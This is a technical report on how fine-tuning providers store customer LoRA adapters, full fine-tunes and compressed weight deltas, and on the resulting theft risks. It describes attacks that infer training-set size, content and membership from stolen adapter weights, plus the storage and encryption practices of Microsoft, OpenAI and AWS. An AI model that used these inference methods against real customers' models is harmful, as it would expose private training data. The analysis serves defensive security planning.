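In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images had been used to train a Stable Diffusion adapter. They noticed that smaller datasets led to larger corrections, probably because a model overfits a few images faster than many. They first trained adapters on known numbers of images. For each layer of a new adapter, they then calculated the strength of each of the r components and found the known adapter with the most similar strengths. Each layer's match counted as one vote for a dataset size.

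| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

The method only chooses from a short list of sizes, which makes the percentages look better than an open-ended estimate would. All these adapters were for image models, so the results may not carry over to text. Adding mirrored copies of the training images reduced the accuracy in the middle row from 86 to 60 percent. Still, *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result on a separate set of Stable Diffusion adapters, where the same kind of measurement gave the right dataset size 73 percent of the time.

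For most companies, the content of a dataset is more sensitive than its size, and Putterman and colleagues could also infer some of that content from image adapters. They trained 3,900 adapters, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and trained a separate network to predict facts about the person, such as facial hair, from the adapter's weights. It was right 91.3 percent of the time on people it had not seen, although a much cruder network reached 72.4 percent. In a second set of adapters, their network identified with 90.4 percent accuracy which of ten kinds of object had been in the training images. *W2T* (2026) reports that adapter weights also contain information about bird species and the emotions in short texts.

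Language model weights leaked less in an experiment by Putterman and colleagues, who trained 2,000 adapters for a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on questions from a random subset of 19 sources. Their best network predicted whether an adapter had been trained on a given source with 62.5 percent accuracy, and their weakest reached 51.6 percent, about chance. The weights revealed much more about quality, and a network could predict each adapter's score on a test of science questions almost exactly. A thief with a large collection might therefore be able to pick out the good adapters without running any.

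A small study from November 2026 also found that text adapters gave only weak clues about their subject. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters on 18 public datasets in five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. From the weights alone, a classifier named the field of an unfamiliar dataset correctly 42 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. With so few datasets, the uncertainty range was 19 to 64 percent, so the result could be luck. When Rane trained the classifier on rank-16 adapters and gave it five rank-64 ones, it labeled all five as medical. His measurements ignored the directions of the weights, and a method that used them might do better.

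The classifier identified a dataset from the same weights much more reliably if it had already seen another adapter trained on that dataset. It then picked the right one of the 18 datasets every time, even when Rane trained the new adapter on a fresh sample. A competitor who suspected that a customer had trained on a particular dataset, and who had a copy of it, could train an adapter on it and compare that adapter with the customer's.

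All these methods need example adapters with known training data, which limits their use against closed models. For a public base such as Llama, the thief can train as many examples as he likes. For a closed base, he can get them only if the provider lets him download adapters from his own fine-tuning jobs or if he steals adapters along with records of their training data. He may not need many, since Salama and colleagues reached about 80 percent accuracy in the 1-to-50 range with six example adapters from a single collection of images.

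### What a thief learns with the base as well

A thief who can also run the customer's model learns more. In Rane's study, the classifier named the field correctly 64 percent of the time from the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. Reading the model's internal activations gave 61 percent, and both results were clearly better than chance. Because the answers alone were enough, anyone with access to the customer's deployment could try this without stealing a file.

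*WARP* (2026) presents a method for estimating the mix of subjects in a model's training data, such as how much was code and how much was medicine. It needs the final weights, the base weights and a sample from the source of the training data. The method approximates the path that training took from the base to the finished model and measures how well examples from each subject fit that path. A thief with an adapter for a public model has both sets of weights but would still need to know roughly where the customer got its data.

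Other attacks, called membership inference, test whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on the notes of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's notes were included would reveal their diagnosis. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen such attacks on LoRA versions of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. The attacker has the adapter, the public base model and a copy of the record to check, but knows nothing about the training settings or the subject of the data.

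The attacks rely on a model usually predicting text from its training data more confidently than other text. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, which causes false alarms. Ran and colleagues reduced this problem by checking how well the base model predicts the same text, so that the score reflects what changed during fine-tuning. They reported results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

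| Llama-2 7B, trained for three epochs on | Best AUC without the base | Best AUC with the base |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

These scores are moderate. An attacker would do clearly better than chance across many records but would often be wrong about a single one, and the average doesn't show how often he could be nearly certain. The attacks also only check records that the attacker already has and don't produce any text. A thief could try to prompt a customer's model into repeating memorized examples, which would be a more serious leak, but neither Ran and colleagues nor the other adapter experiments described here measured how often that works.

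The column without the base applies to a thief who holds one merged copy of a closed model, because he can run the model but has no base to compare it with. If he steals enough merged copies to recover the base with Spectral DeTuning, he can make the comparison, which raised the score on the medical questions from 0.689 to 0.775. Spectral DeTuning could therefore hurt customers more than it hurts the provider, whose model the thief already has.

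Training length mattered more than the choice of attack. When Ran and colleagues trained for ten epochs instead of three, the best attack scores approached 1.0, especially for Llama-2, because the models had begun to memorize their training examples. A service that keeps checkpoints from the last three epochs of each job, as Microsoft's does, therefore keeps the versions most likely to reveal their training data, even if the customer deploys an earlier one. Deleting the later checkpoints once the customer has chosen a version removes the copies that reveal the most.

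Customers can also reduce the leak during training. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, lowered the best score by as much as 0.154 while performance stayed fairly stable. Limiting the adapter to certain matrices also helped. With an adapter on only one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer of Llama-2, the best score on news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.585, while the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 1.098 to 1.110. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training, either failed to reduce the risk or made the models less useful.

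## Measurements of whether providers need to keep full copies

A provider that trained only adapters and never merged them into the base model would create no standalone copies for its customers, but this is practical only if adapters learn well enough. For customers who need full fine-tuning, the provider could store only the difference between each model's weights and the base model's.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

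Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 2025 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512. The main tests used one dataset of instructions and one of reasoning problems. For each rank, the researchers tried a range of learning rates (the size of the steps that training takes) and kept the best result. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

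The comparison used log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text it should produce. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. This is probably because a small adapter can hold only a limited amount of information.

Thinking Machines cites earlier research on synthetic data that found neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Memorizing a typical training set takes about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the rank-16 adapter with 207 million parameters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model could memorize about 400 million tokens. A customer's 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens. The estimate is crude, because learning a task takes less capacity than memorizing its examples, and the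 researchers can't yet predict exactly when an adapter will run out of capacity.

Results from a clinical note-taking test by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, roughly fit the estimate. Each example had about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 30,000 examples, or about 30 million output tokens, adapters of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-4 adapter can store about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million. The agreement may be partly luck, particularly if Baseten used a model of a different size.

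Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, can use even smaller adapters. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. With the usual algorithms, each attempt provides about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters.

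LoRA performed poorly in three situations. The first was when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. The second was when each training step used a large batch of examples, which hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. The third was when only the attention matrices had adapters. These adapters had 0.25 billion parameters but did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices with 0.24 billion. A provider can avoid the last two problems by using small batches and putting adapters on all the large matrices, so only a dataset too big for the adapter gives it a lasting reason to offer full fine-tuning.

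### Why full fine-tunes persist

Two studies from 2026 found larger gaps. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-512 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on the same mathematics data as an existing full fine-tune. Even with about 1 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the model, the adapter scored 74.4 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 88.9 percent for the full fine-tune. On harder competition problems, the adapter scored 49.8 percent and the full fine-tune 61.2 percent.

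Capacity could explain much of this gap. The dataset behind the full fine-tune comes in sizes up to 14 million examples. If the solutions averaged only 200 tokens, 14 million of them would carry 2.8 billion bits, more than the 2.1 billion the adapter could hold. But Li and colleagues report only one peak learning rate for LoRA and no search for the best one, so some of the gap may come from the training settings.

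Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Weaving*, trained specialized versions of Llama 3.1 8B by full fine-tuning, compressed them, and compared them with LoRA versions. On competition mathematics, the compressed full fine-tunes scored 62.5, the LoRA versions 49.3, and the original model 51.9. On seven other tests, the gap between the compressed and LoRA versions ranged from 1 to about 8 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that full-parameter adaptation "remains essential" for strong specialization. However, LoRA training made the model worse at competition mathematics. An adapter that is too small should learn less, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce the score, which again suggests that the settings were at fault.

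Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the result. Both 2026 studies propose methods for compressing full fine-tunes, which are useful only if LoRA is not good enough, and the two studies share a researcher. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning and wants to make it cheap. Its experiments were the most careful about learning rates, but its main comparisons measured log loss rather than scores on practical tasks.

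The two methods can also reach the same score while changing a model in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A customer who cares how a model handles unusual requests might therefore have reason to prefer one method even when the scores are equal.

An adapter is probably enough for an ordinary customer. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands of training examples, which even a low-rank adapter can usually absorb. The case for full fine-tuning is strongest for customers with millions of examples, who are probably few but have invested the most in their models.

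### Storing the difference instead of the model

An uncompressed weight delta is as large as the model, but it can usually be compressed more than the model because most of the changes it records are tiny.

Suppose a provider keeps one base model of size M and K customer versions of it, and that compression reduces each delta to a fraction ρ of its original size. Li and colleagues give the total storage as

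(1 + ρK)M

The 1 stands for the base model. For the example service with 3,000 saved versions of a 140 GB model, compressing each version to one-eighth of its size gives (1 + 3,000/8) × 140 GB, or about 53 TB, compared with 420 TB for whole copies. With thousands of versions, the base model adds almost nothing to the total, which depends almost entirely on ρ.

How small ρ can be depends on whether the provider must recover the exact model. Lossless compression restores every bit of the original file. Lossy compression saves more space by discarding some detail, so the restored model is an approximation.

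### Lossless deltas

Earlier lossless methods mostly compressed each model separately. ZipNN (2024) rearranges the bytes of the weights to group similar parts of different numbers, which makes the file easier to compress. A file compressed this way is still a standalone copy, because anyone can unpack it without the base model.

In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) designed zLLM, later renamed ZipLLM, a lossless compression system that uses the base model. Their data came from Hugging Face's public collection, where fine-tuned models made up 99 percent of the 3.3 petabytes they counted as base or fine-tuned language models.

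To compress a fine-tuned model, the system first pairs each weight with its original value in the base model. It then compares each pair bit by bit with an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Finally, an ordinary compression program shrinks the result.

Most large language models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven give the mantissa (its finer digits). A small change to a weight might look like this:

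| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weight, 0.75 | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 |
| Fine-tuned weight, 0.75390625 | 0 | 01111110 | 1000001 |
| XOR of the two | 0 | 00000000 | 0000001 |

Fifteen of the sixteen resulting bits are zero, and long runs of zeros compress very well. To restore the fine-tuned weight, the system XORs the stored result with the base weight. This always returns the exact original bits, whereas subtracting two numbers and adding the difference back can introduce rounding errors.

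A small change to a weight can flip many of its bits. Raising a weight from 0.99609375 to 1, a change of about 0.0039, increases the exponent by one and turns all seven mantissa bits from 1 to 0, so eight bits differ. Wang and colleagues simulated typical fine-tuning and found that, on average, between 3.5 and 6 of each weight's 16 bits differed. In real models from the same family, most of the differences were in the last mantissa bits, and the sign almost never changed.

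Before compressing anything, the system removes exact duplicates. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) for each file and each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix). If the store already has a tensor with the same hash, the system keeps a reference to it instead of a second copy. This saves space when fine-tuning leaves some of a model's tensors unchanged. If a model's records don't list its base model, the system looks for the known model whose bits are most similar.

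Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,742 public models that took up 20.16 TB.

| Method | Storage saved |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicate files | 3.8% |
| Removing duplicate tensors | 11.1% |
| Removing duplicate chunks of files, as Hugging Face does | 12.1% |
| ZipNN, after removing duplicate files | About 35% |
| The full system | 49.5% |

*ZipLLM* (2026), the final version of the paper, increased the sample to 3,048 models and reported a higher saving of 54.1 percent. The conference slides give a median saving of about 50 percent from delta compression alone, so ρ is roughly one-half for an exact delta.

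A provider would know the base of every customer model and have fewer bases to deal with than this public collection has, which should help it save space. But it would also have fewer duplicate uploads, so removing duplicates would save less. The sample's 388 adapters made up 22 percent of its models but only about 0.1 percent of the space it took up.

On a 48-core machine, the 2025 version unpacked models at 1,220 MB per second, a rate that would rebuild a 140 GB model in about two minutes. So a provider could keep rarely used full fine-tunes as deltas and rebuild them when customers need them.

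### Lossy deltas and their cost

DeltaZip (2023) applied lossy compression to the deltas of full fine-tunes to reduce their GPU memory use. BitDelta later reduced each weight change to a single bit. Li and colleagues found that such methods worked on lightly trained models but failed on heavily trained ones, and designed D-QRELO to fix this.

D-QRELO first records whether each weight went up or down and the average size of the changes in the matrix. If four weights changed by 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002, the average size is 0.002, and the method stores the changes as 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The remaining errors are 0.001, 0.001, 0 and 0, which are smaller on average than the changes. D-QRELO then approximates the table of errors with the product of two thin matrices, the same form a LoRA adapter uses, but calculates them directly, without training.

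The up-or-down bits alone take up one-sixteenth as much space as a 16-bit model, so the method can't compress further than that. Li and colleagues compressed to one-eighth, leaving a sixteenth for the thin matrices. For a square matrix 8,192 wide, this allows a rank of 256.

At this ratio, scores fell by 6.17 percent on average across five heavily trained models. They fell by 14 percent with the best earlier method and 56 percent with BitDelta, though BitDelta's files were half as large. Results varied a lot between models, and the worst came from one of three more models that Li and colleagues report separately.

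| Model | Test | Full fine-tune | After D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | School mathematics | 88.93 | 84.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | Programming | 30.40 | 24.91 |
| Qwen3 30B | Professional knowledge | 74.13 | 75.88 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 92.65 | 92.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 44.17 | 23.83 |

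The last model lost almost half its score on the hardest problems. A provider can't know in advance which customers' models would have such a loss, so it would have to test each compressed model, and it might not have the customer's tests.

The losses are largest for the models that most need full fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, the average weight moved by 0.0005 with 100,000 examples and by 0.0021 with 14 million. If every change in a matrix doubles, the squared error of a low-rank approximation quadruples. Customers with small datasets have deltas that compress easily, but they could have used an adapter instead. The same pattern probably applies to lossless deltas, because larger changes flip more bits.

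Training an adapter directly also worked better than extracting one from a fully fine-tuned model. When Li and colleagues reduced the delta of the full mathematics model to a low-rank adapter, it averaged 51.8 percent on the two mathematics tests. An adapter of about the same size that they trained directly averaged 62.1 percent, and D-QRELO averaged 71.1 percent. For customers with very large datasets, full fine-tuning followed by good compression may therefore give a better model than LoRA in the same storage space.

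Scores fell much less in the tests by Shi and colleagues. When they compressed the deltas of three specialized Llama models, the average score fell from 60.0 to 59.8. The base model scored 50.8. One step of their method would be a poor fit for a commercial service, because it extracts what the specialized models have in common and adds it to the shared base, which would put one customer's training into a model that every customer uses. Without this step the average was 59.6, so a provider would lose little by leaving it out.

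Whether a small loss is acceptable depends on what the provider has promised. Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that it would not accept lossy compression because users expect to download exactly the file they uploaded. A fine-tuning service has more freedom because its customers may never see the file. Still, a customer who tested and approved a model would reasonably expect to keep using that exact model.

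### What happens if the base is lost

A delta can't be used without the base model, so a provider that loses the base also loses every fine-tune it stored as a delta. In the example service, that would be all 3,000 versions. A fine-tune stored as a full copy would still work.

An XOR delta also requires the exact base it was computed from. A newer version of the same model or a copy converted to a less precise number format won't work, because any bit that differs in the base will be wrong in the restored model. Wang and colleagues' system therefore stores the hashes of the base tensors with each delta so that it can find the right ones later.

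Repeated fine-tuning can make a model depend on more stored deltas. If a customer refines a model four times and the provider stores each version as a delta from the one before it, restoring the newest version takes the base and all four deltas. The provider can avoid this by storing each version as a delta from the original base, although the later deltas may be larger.

A provider that stores customer models as deltas has to keep the base model, with reliable backups, for as long as it keeps any model derived from it. Each backup is another standalone copy of the provider's most sensitive file, but a few well-guarded backups are much easier to protect than 3,000 customer copies.

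### What deltas would change for a thief

The researchers who developed these compression methods wanted to reduce costs and did not study theft. The security consequences are an inference from how the methods work.

If the base model is closed and stored elsewhere, a thief who steals the deltas doesn't get a standalone copy of any model. Storing full fine-tunes as deltas therefore gives the provider most of the protection that adapters would, without limiting its largest customers to LoRA.

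An XOR delta reveals a little about the base model. When fine-tuning moves a weight across a boundary such as 1, a long run of bits flips, so a thief who sees such a run can guess that the base weight was near such a boundary. The thief still doesn't know the weight's sign and has only hints about its size, which is far too little to reconstruct a working model.

The protection depends on keeping the delta and the base separate, and a system designed only to save space may not do so. Wang and colleagues' system stores all unique tensors in one shared pool and fetches both the delta and the matching base tensor from it. Anyone who can read the whole pool can rebuild every model in it. To get any security benefit, a provider would have to move the base to a different system with its own encryption keys and administrators.

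To serve a full fine-tune, a server has to combine the base and the delta, which puts a standalone copy of the model in its memory. If the server also saves that copy to disk so that it can restart faster, the provider again has the kind of file it was trying to avoid. Rebuilding takes only minutes, so a provider could forbid these saved copies and accept slower restarts.

The program that rebuilds the models also needs protection, because it can read both stores. A thief who takes control of it can obtain the finished weights of any customer's model, so the program should count as an access route to the base model. However, it is easier to watch than a store of merged files, because a provider can record every rebuild and check that it matches a customer's deployment.

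Storing deltas separately from the base model does not protect customers whose base model is public. Compression also makes their deltas faster to steal. At 100 megabits per second, a 140 GB model takes more than three hours to copy, but about 23 minutes when compressed to one-eighth of its size.

The table applies these results to the example service with 3,000 saved versions of a closed 140 GB model. The compression ratios come from tests on other models, so the table's sizes are rough estimates.

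| How the provider stores the versions | Storage | Restores the exact model? | Standalone copies among the customer files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copies | 420 TB | Yes | 3,000 |
| Whole copies, compressed one by one (ZipNN) | About 270 TB | Yes | 3,000 |
| Lossless deltas and one base | About 210 TB | Yes | None |
| Lossy deltas at one-eighth size and one base | About 53 TB | No | None |
| Rank-16 adapters and one base | Under 2 TB | Yes | None |

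## What provider documentation says is created for each customer

A provider could offer fine-tuning without storing extra standalone copies of its closed models, either by keeping adapters separate or by saving full fine-tunes as deltas. Outsiders have to rely on customer documentation to learn whether providers do this. Customers need to know a model's name, its price and how to send it requests, but not what kind of file the name refers to. Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon are therefore fairly precise about how many versions a job creates but vague about what each version consists of.

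### Microsoft Foundry

As of May 2026, Microsoft doesn't specify in its fine-tuning guide whether it keeps LoRA adapters separate or merges them into the base model. It also describes LoRA imprecisely, as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one, when only the added correction is low-rank. This doesn't affect customers, but it makes the wording weak evidence of what the stored file contains.

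Microsoft is more exact about the number of versions. Three remain after a job: the finished model and two checkpoints from the epochs before it. Pausing a job creates another checkpoint, once the service has tested the partly trained model for safety. Microsoft doesn't state whether this checkpoint counts toward the three, so a job with several pauses might leave more.

Customers can add further copies themselves. In August 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) announced a feature that copies a checkpoint to another region (a group of data centers in one area) or another subscription (a billing account) within the same organization. The customer can train and deploy the copy independently, and it remains if the customer deletes the original.

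The copy keeps the original's name but doesn't appear in Microsoft's web portal or in the list of checkpoints that the API returns, so an administrator who counts models using either would miss it. The receiving account must accept connections from the public internet, at least while the customer sends the copy request. A company that normally blocks such connections has to allow them briefly for that account.

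Deploying a model can also move it. Microsoft's deployment guide covers running a model in a different region or subscription from the one that trained it, or in another organization's account. Deploying to another organization requires an access token from each side and contributor rights on both. An attacker who stole credentials with those rights could presumably deploy a customer's model in their own account. The attacker could then use the model but wouldn't have its weights, which would hurt the customer without exposing the base model. As Microsoft describes them, neither copying nor deployment produces a file that anyone can download.

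### Where Microsoft's copies go

Microsoft offers three training tiers, and only the Standard tier guarantees that the customer's data stays in one region. In *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*, Voutila (2025) announced the Global tier for customers in twelve additional regions and warned that the training data and "the resulting model weights may be copied to another Azure region". Microsoft's guide also describes weights going to the training region, but these could be the weights of the base model, an earlier customer model or the new model, whereas Voutila mentions only the new model. Neither source gives a date by which the weights are removed from the other region.

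The Developer tier, the cheapest, uses idle machines, so Microsoft may interrupt a job and resume it later. To resume without starting over, the service must have saved the current weights, and probably the optimizer state too. Microsoft doesn't describe these files.

Customers who fine-tune open models have the least choice of tier. Microsoft doesn't offer the Standard tier for Llama 3.3, Qwen, Ministral or gpt-oss, which leaves only tiers that don't guarantee location. These are also the models for which a stolen adapter reveals the most.

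The location of a deployed model also depends on the option the customer chooses. Standard deployment keeps data within a region. With Global Standard, Microsoft may temporarily store the custom weights outside the customer's chosen geography (an area larger than a region, such as the European Union). When Microsoft introduced Global Standard, it said this outside storage happens while the model answers requests.

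Microsoft's privacy documentation, however, states that a Global deployment affects only where Microsoft processes requests, and that data at rest stays in the customer's geography. Both statements can be true if Microsoft doesn't count a temporary copy of the weights as data at rest, or if the promise covers only data such as uploaded files and saved conversations. A customer who read only the privacy page could reasonably conclude that the weights never leave that geography.

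Microsoft encrypts stored data with its own keys by default, using the AES-256 cipher, and lets customers add their own key, though some preview features may not support customer keys. Microsoft describes fine-tuned models as encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", meaning when they aren't loaded to answer requests. A server has to decrypt weights to compute with them, so some exception is unavoidable, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the exception covers only the server's memory or also copies on its disk.

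The privacy page also shows that Microsoft stores OpenAI's models in its own data centers, separately from any service that OpenAI operates. Microsoft therefore holds the file for a customer's version of GPT-4.1 on Foundry, and if it merges that file with the base model, most of the secret information at risk belongs to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI means by a "full" checkpoint

OpenAI's own service, like Microsoft's, keeps three versions. It creates "a full model checkpoint" at the end of each epoch and saves only those from the last three, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to training on example answers. The platform closed to new customers in May 2026, though existing ones could continue to train models for some months.

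The word "full" could mean that each checkpoint is a complete set of weights, and therefore a standalone copy of a closed model, or only that each checkpoint works as a complete model when the customer sends it a request. The rest of OpenAI's wording favors the second meaning because it describes what customers can do with a checkpoint. The same passage begins with "Checkpoints are models you can use". An older version of the guide, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning*, which survives on a third-party site, calls checkpoints "themselves full models" that customers can use through the ordinary API.

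The record that the API returns for each checkpoint fits this reading. OpenAI's technical reference *Checkpoints* lists the record's contents as an identifier, a creation time, the model's name, the job it came from, the training step and some measures of accuracy. The record has no field for a file, a size or a download link. The customer puts the model's name in requests, and the service finds the weights.

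Microsoft describes its checkpoints in almost the same way as OpenAI, as fully functional versions of a model, although it trains them with LoRA. Both companies have offered fine-tuning of GPT-4.1, so a checkpoint on OpenAI's service could just as well be an adapter that the server combines with the base model.

OpenAI has mentioned adapters only indirectly. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (April 2024) introduced checkpoints and promised "one full fine-tuned model checkpoint" per epoch. It also described a separate program in which OpenAI's staff help large customers, using techniques "beyond the fine-tuning API" that include parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, "at a larger scale". The word "beyond" might mean that the ordinary service trains all the weights, but "at a larger scale" might mean that it already uses parameter-efficient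 methods on a smaller scale. OpenAI doesn't state in any of these documents where it stores customer weights or whose key encrypts them.

### Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker

Amazon's documentation is the clearest evidence that a provider makes full fine-tunes of its own closed models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells fine-tuning of Nova, Amazon's own family of models, through two services. Bedrock runs the whole process for the customer, while SageMaker gives the customer more control over training. As of August 2026, AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists both LoRA and full-rank training, AWS's name for full fine-tuning.

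AWS's *Model Customization using SageMaker Training Job*, part of the manual for its programming tools, lists an optional setting that selects the training type, either LORA or FULL. When AWS introduced Nova customization, it listed full and parameter-efficient versions of both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. AWS later announced that SageMaker could also serve full-rank customized Nova models on machine types the customer selects. A customer can therefore make and run a full fine-tune of a closed model, and the result is a standalone copy unless Amazon stores it as a delta.

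According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, a job writes its finished weights as a checkpoint to a service-managed bucket, which is storage run by SageMaker instead of the customer. This presumably keeps customers from downloading a closed model. It also puts many customers' full fine-tunes in storage that one company manages, where a single compromised administrator might be able to read them all. AWS doesn't state how many checkpoints a Nova job keeps.

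One of SageMaker's options runs training on clusters of machines that the customer creates and manages. The Nova weights have to reach those machines before training can start. AWS calls the machine groups "restricted", which suggests it limits what the customer can do on them, but AWS doesn't explain the limits in its overview.

A Nova model may be stored in two places. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes how a customer can import a Nova model from SageMaker into Bedrock, which then stores and manages it. An import normally makes a second copy, and AWS doesn't mention removing the first.

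AWS handles copying between regions much as Microsoft does. By default, a Bedrock model exists only in the region and account where it was created, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), a draft for Amazon's European cloud. A customer who receives a model from another account must copy it to a region before using it, so sharing a model with a partner company also adds a copy. According to AWS's *Copy a model to a Region*, the customer can choose an encryption key for the new copy, so the two copies may have different keys.

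### Who holds the key at Amazon

AWS's *Encryption of custom models* gives the most detailed account of encryption keys. By default, Bedrock encrypts custom models with keys that AWS owns, and customers can't see these keys or audit their use. Customers can instead choose a key they manage through AWS's key service, which holds keys and uses them on request.

When a customer makes that choice, the encryption takes several steps:

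1. The customer gives Bedrock a grant, a permission to use the key for certain operations.
2. Bedrock asks the key service for a data key, a second key that will encrypt the model itself.
3. The key service returns the data key along with a version of it encrypted under the customer's key.
4. Bedrock encrypts the model's files with the data key and later asks the key service to decrypt the stored version whenever it needs to read the model.

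The main grant lasts as long as the model is in use. For a task such as copying the model to another region, Bedrock creates a narrower grant and retires it when the task ends. The customer can withdraw Bedrock's access at any time, and Bedrock then can't read the model.

This protects against someone who copies the encrypted files from storage. It does much less against a thief who controls Bedrock itself, because Bedrock holds the grant and can request decryption. If the file is a merged or full-rank model, the safety of Amazon's secret weights also depends partly on how carefully each customer manages its key permissions.

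In November 2025, AWS didn't support customer-managed encryption keys for the service-managed SageMaker buckets that hold Nova models and used SageMaker's keys instead. By August 2026, customers could supply a key for the output bucket, and they had to supply the same key again to train the model further or import it into Bedrock.

AWS also warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of its training data in its answers, and advises customers to remove confidential material before training. Bedrock doesn't keep the training files after a job finishes, so the model's weights may then be the only thing in Bedrock that still contains traces of the customer's data.

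### The services compared

In the table, "not stated" means the provider doesn't answer the question in the guides discussed here, though it may do so elsewhere. The table doesn't cover Google, Together AI, Fireworks or Thinking Machines, which also offer fine-tuning and may store customer models differently.

| Service and date | Form of the stored weights | Versions kept per job | Copies in other regions | Where stored | Encryption key |
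|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | LoRA training; adapter or merged not stated | Final model and two checkpoints, plus any from pauses | Global training, customer copies, some deployments | Customer's account and geography, with exceptions for Global options | Microsoft's; customer's own optional |
| OpenAI, after May 2026 | Not stated ("full model checkpoint") | Last three epochs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
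| Amazon Bedrock, undated; copying rules from January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | At the customer's request | AWS, in the region and account that created the model | AWS's; customer's own optional |
| Amazon SageMaker (Nova), August 2026 | LoRA or full-rank, as the customer chooses | Not stated | Not stated | Bucket owned by Amazon | Customer's own optional; SageMaker's as of November 2025 |

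The documentation is incomplete on the points that matter most for the base model. Only SageMaker's guides show that some customer jobs train every weight of a closed model, and none of the four sets of documentation establishes that a service keeps its adapters unmerged.

### An inventory of one Microsoft job

Suppose a customer with an account in Microsoft's France Central region fine-tunes GPT-4.1 for three epochs in the Global tier. The customer then copies the checkpoint from the second epoch to an account in Sweden Central, where it has already run a fine-tuning job, as Microsoft requires. It doesn't pause the GPT-4.1 job or deploy the model.

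| What the job may leave | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, from the third epoch | France | Documented |
| Checkpoint from the first epoch | France | Documented |
| Checkpoint from the second epoch | France | Documented |
| Copy of the second checkpoint | Sweden | Documented, but missing from the portal and the list of checkpoints |
| Weights in the training region | A region that Microsoft chooses | Documented, but not which versions or for how long |
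| Training file and results file | France; training data also in the training region | Documented; these hold data, not weights |
| Separate checkpoint for the third epoch, identical to the final model | France | Possible |
| Merged copy of any version | Any of these places | Possible |
| Optimizer state and other working files | Training region | Possible |
| Copy that Microsoft loads to test the model for safety | Unknown | Test documented; stored copy possible |
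| Replicas and backups | Another region in the same geography | Possible |

The customer sees three versions in France. The copy in Sweden makes four, and if the training region also holds all three versions, the total is seven. Microsoft's documentation is consistent with storing them as either adapters or merged models. Microsoft doesn't publish GPT-4.1's size, but for the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, seven rank-16 adapters, which can't run by themselves, would take up about 4 GB, and seven standalone merged models would take up 980 GB.

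The evidence for the last row is weak. According to an answer on Microsoft's public question forum, the company may replicate data between regions of the same geography to protect it if one region fails. The answer isn't a commitment and doesn't mention model weights. Some replication is still very likely, because it would be careless to keep a paying customer's model on a single disk.

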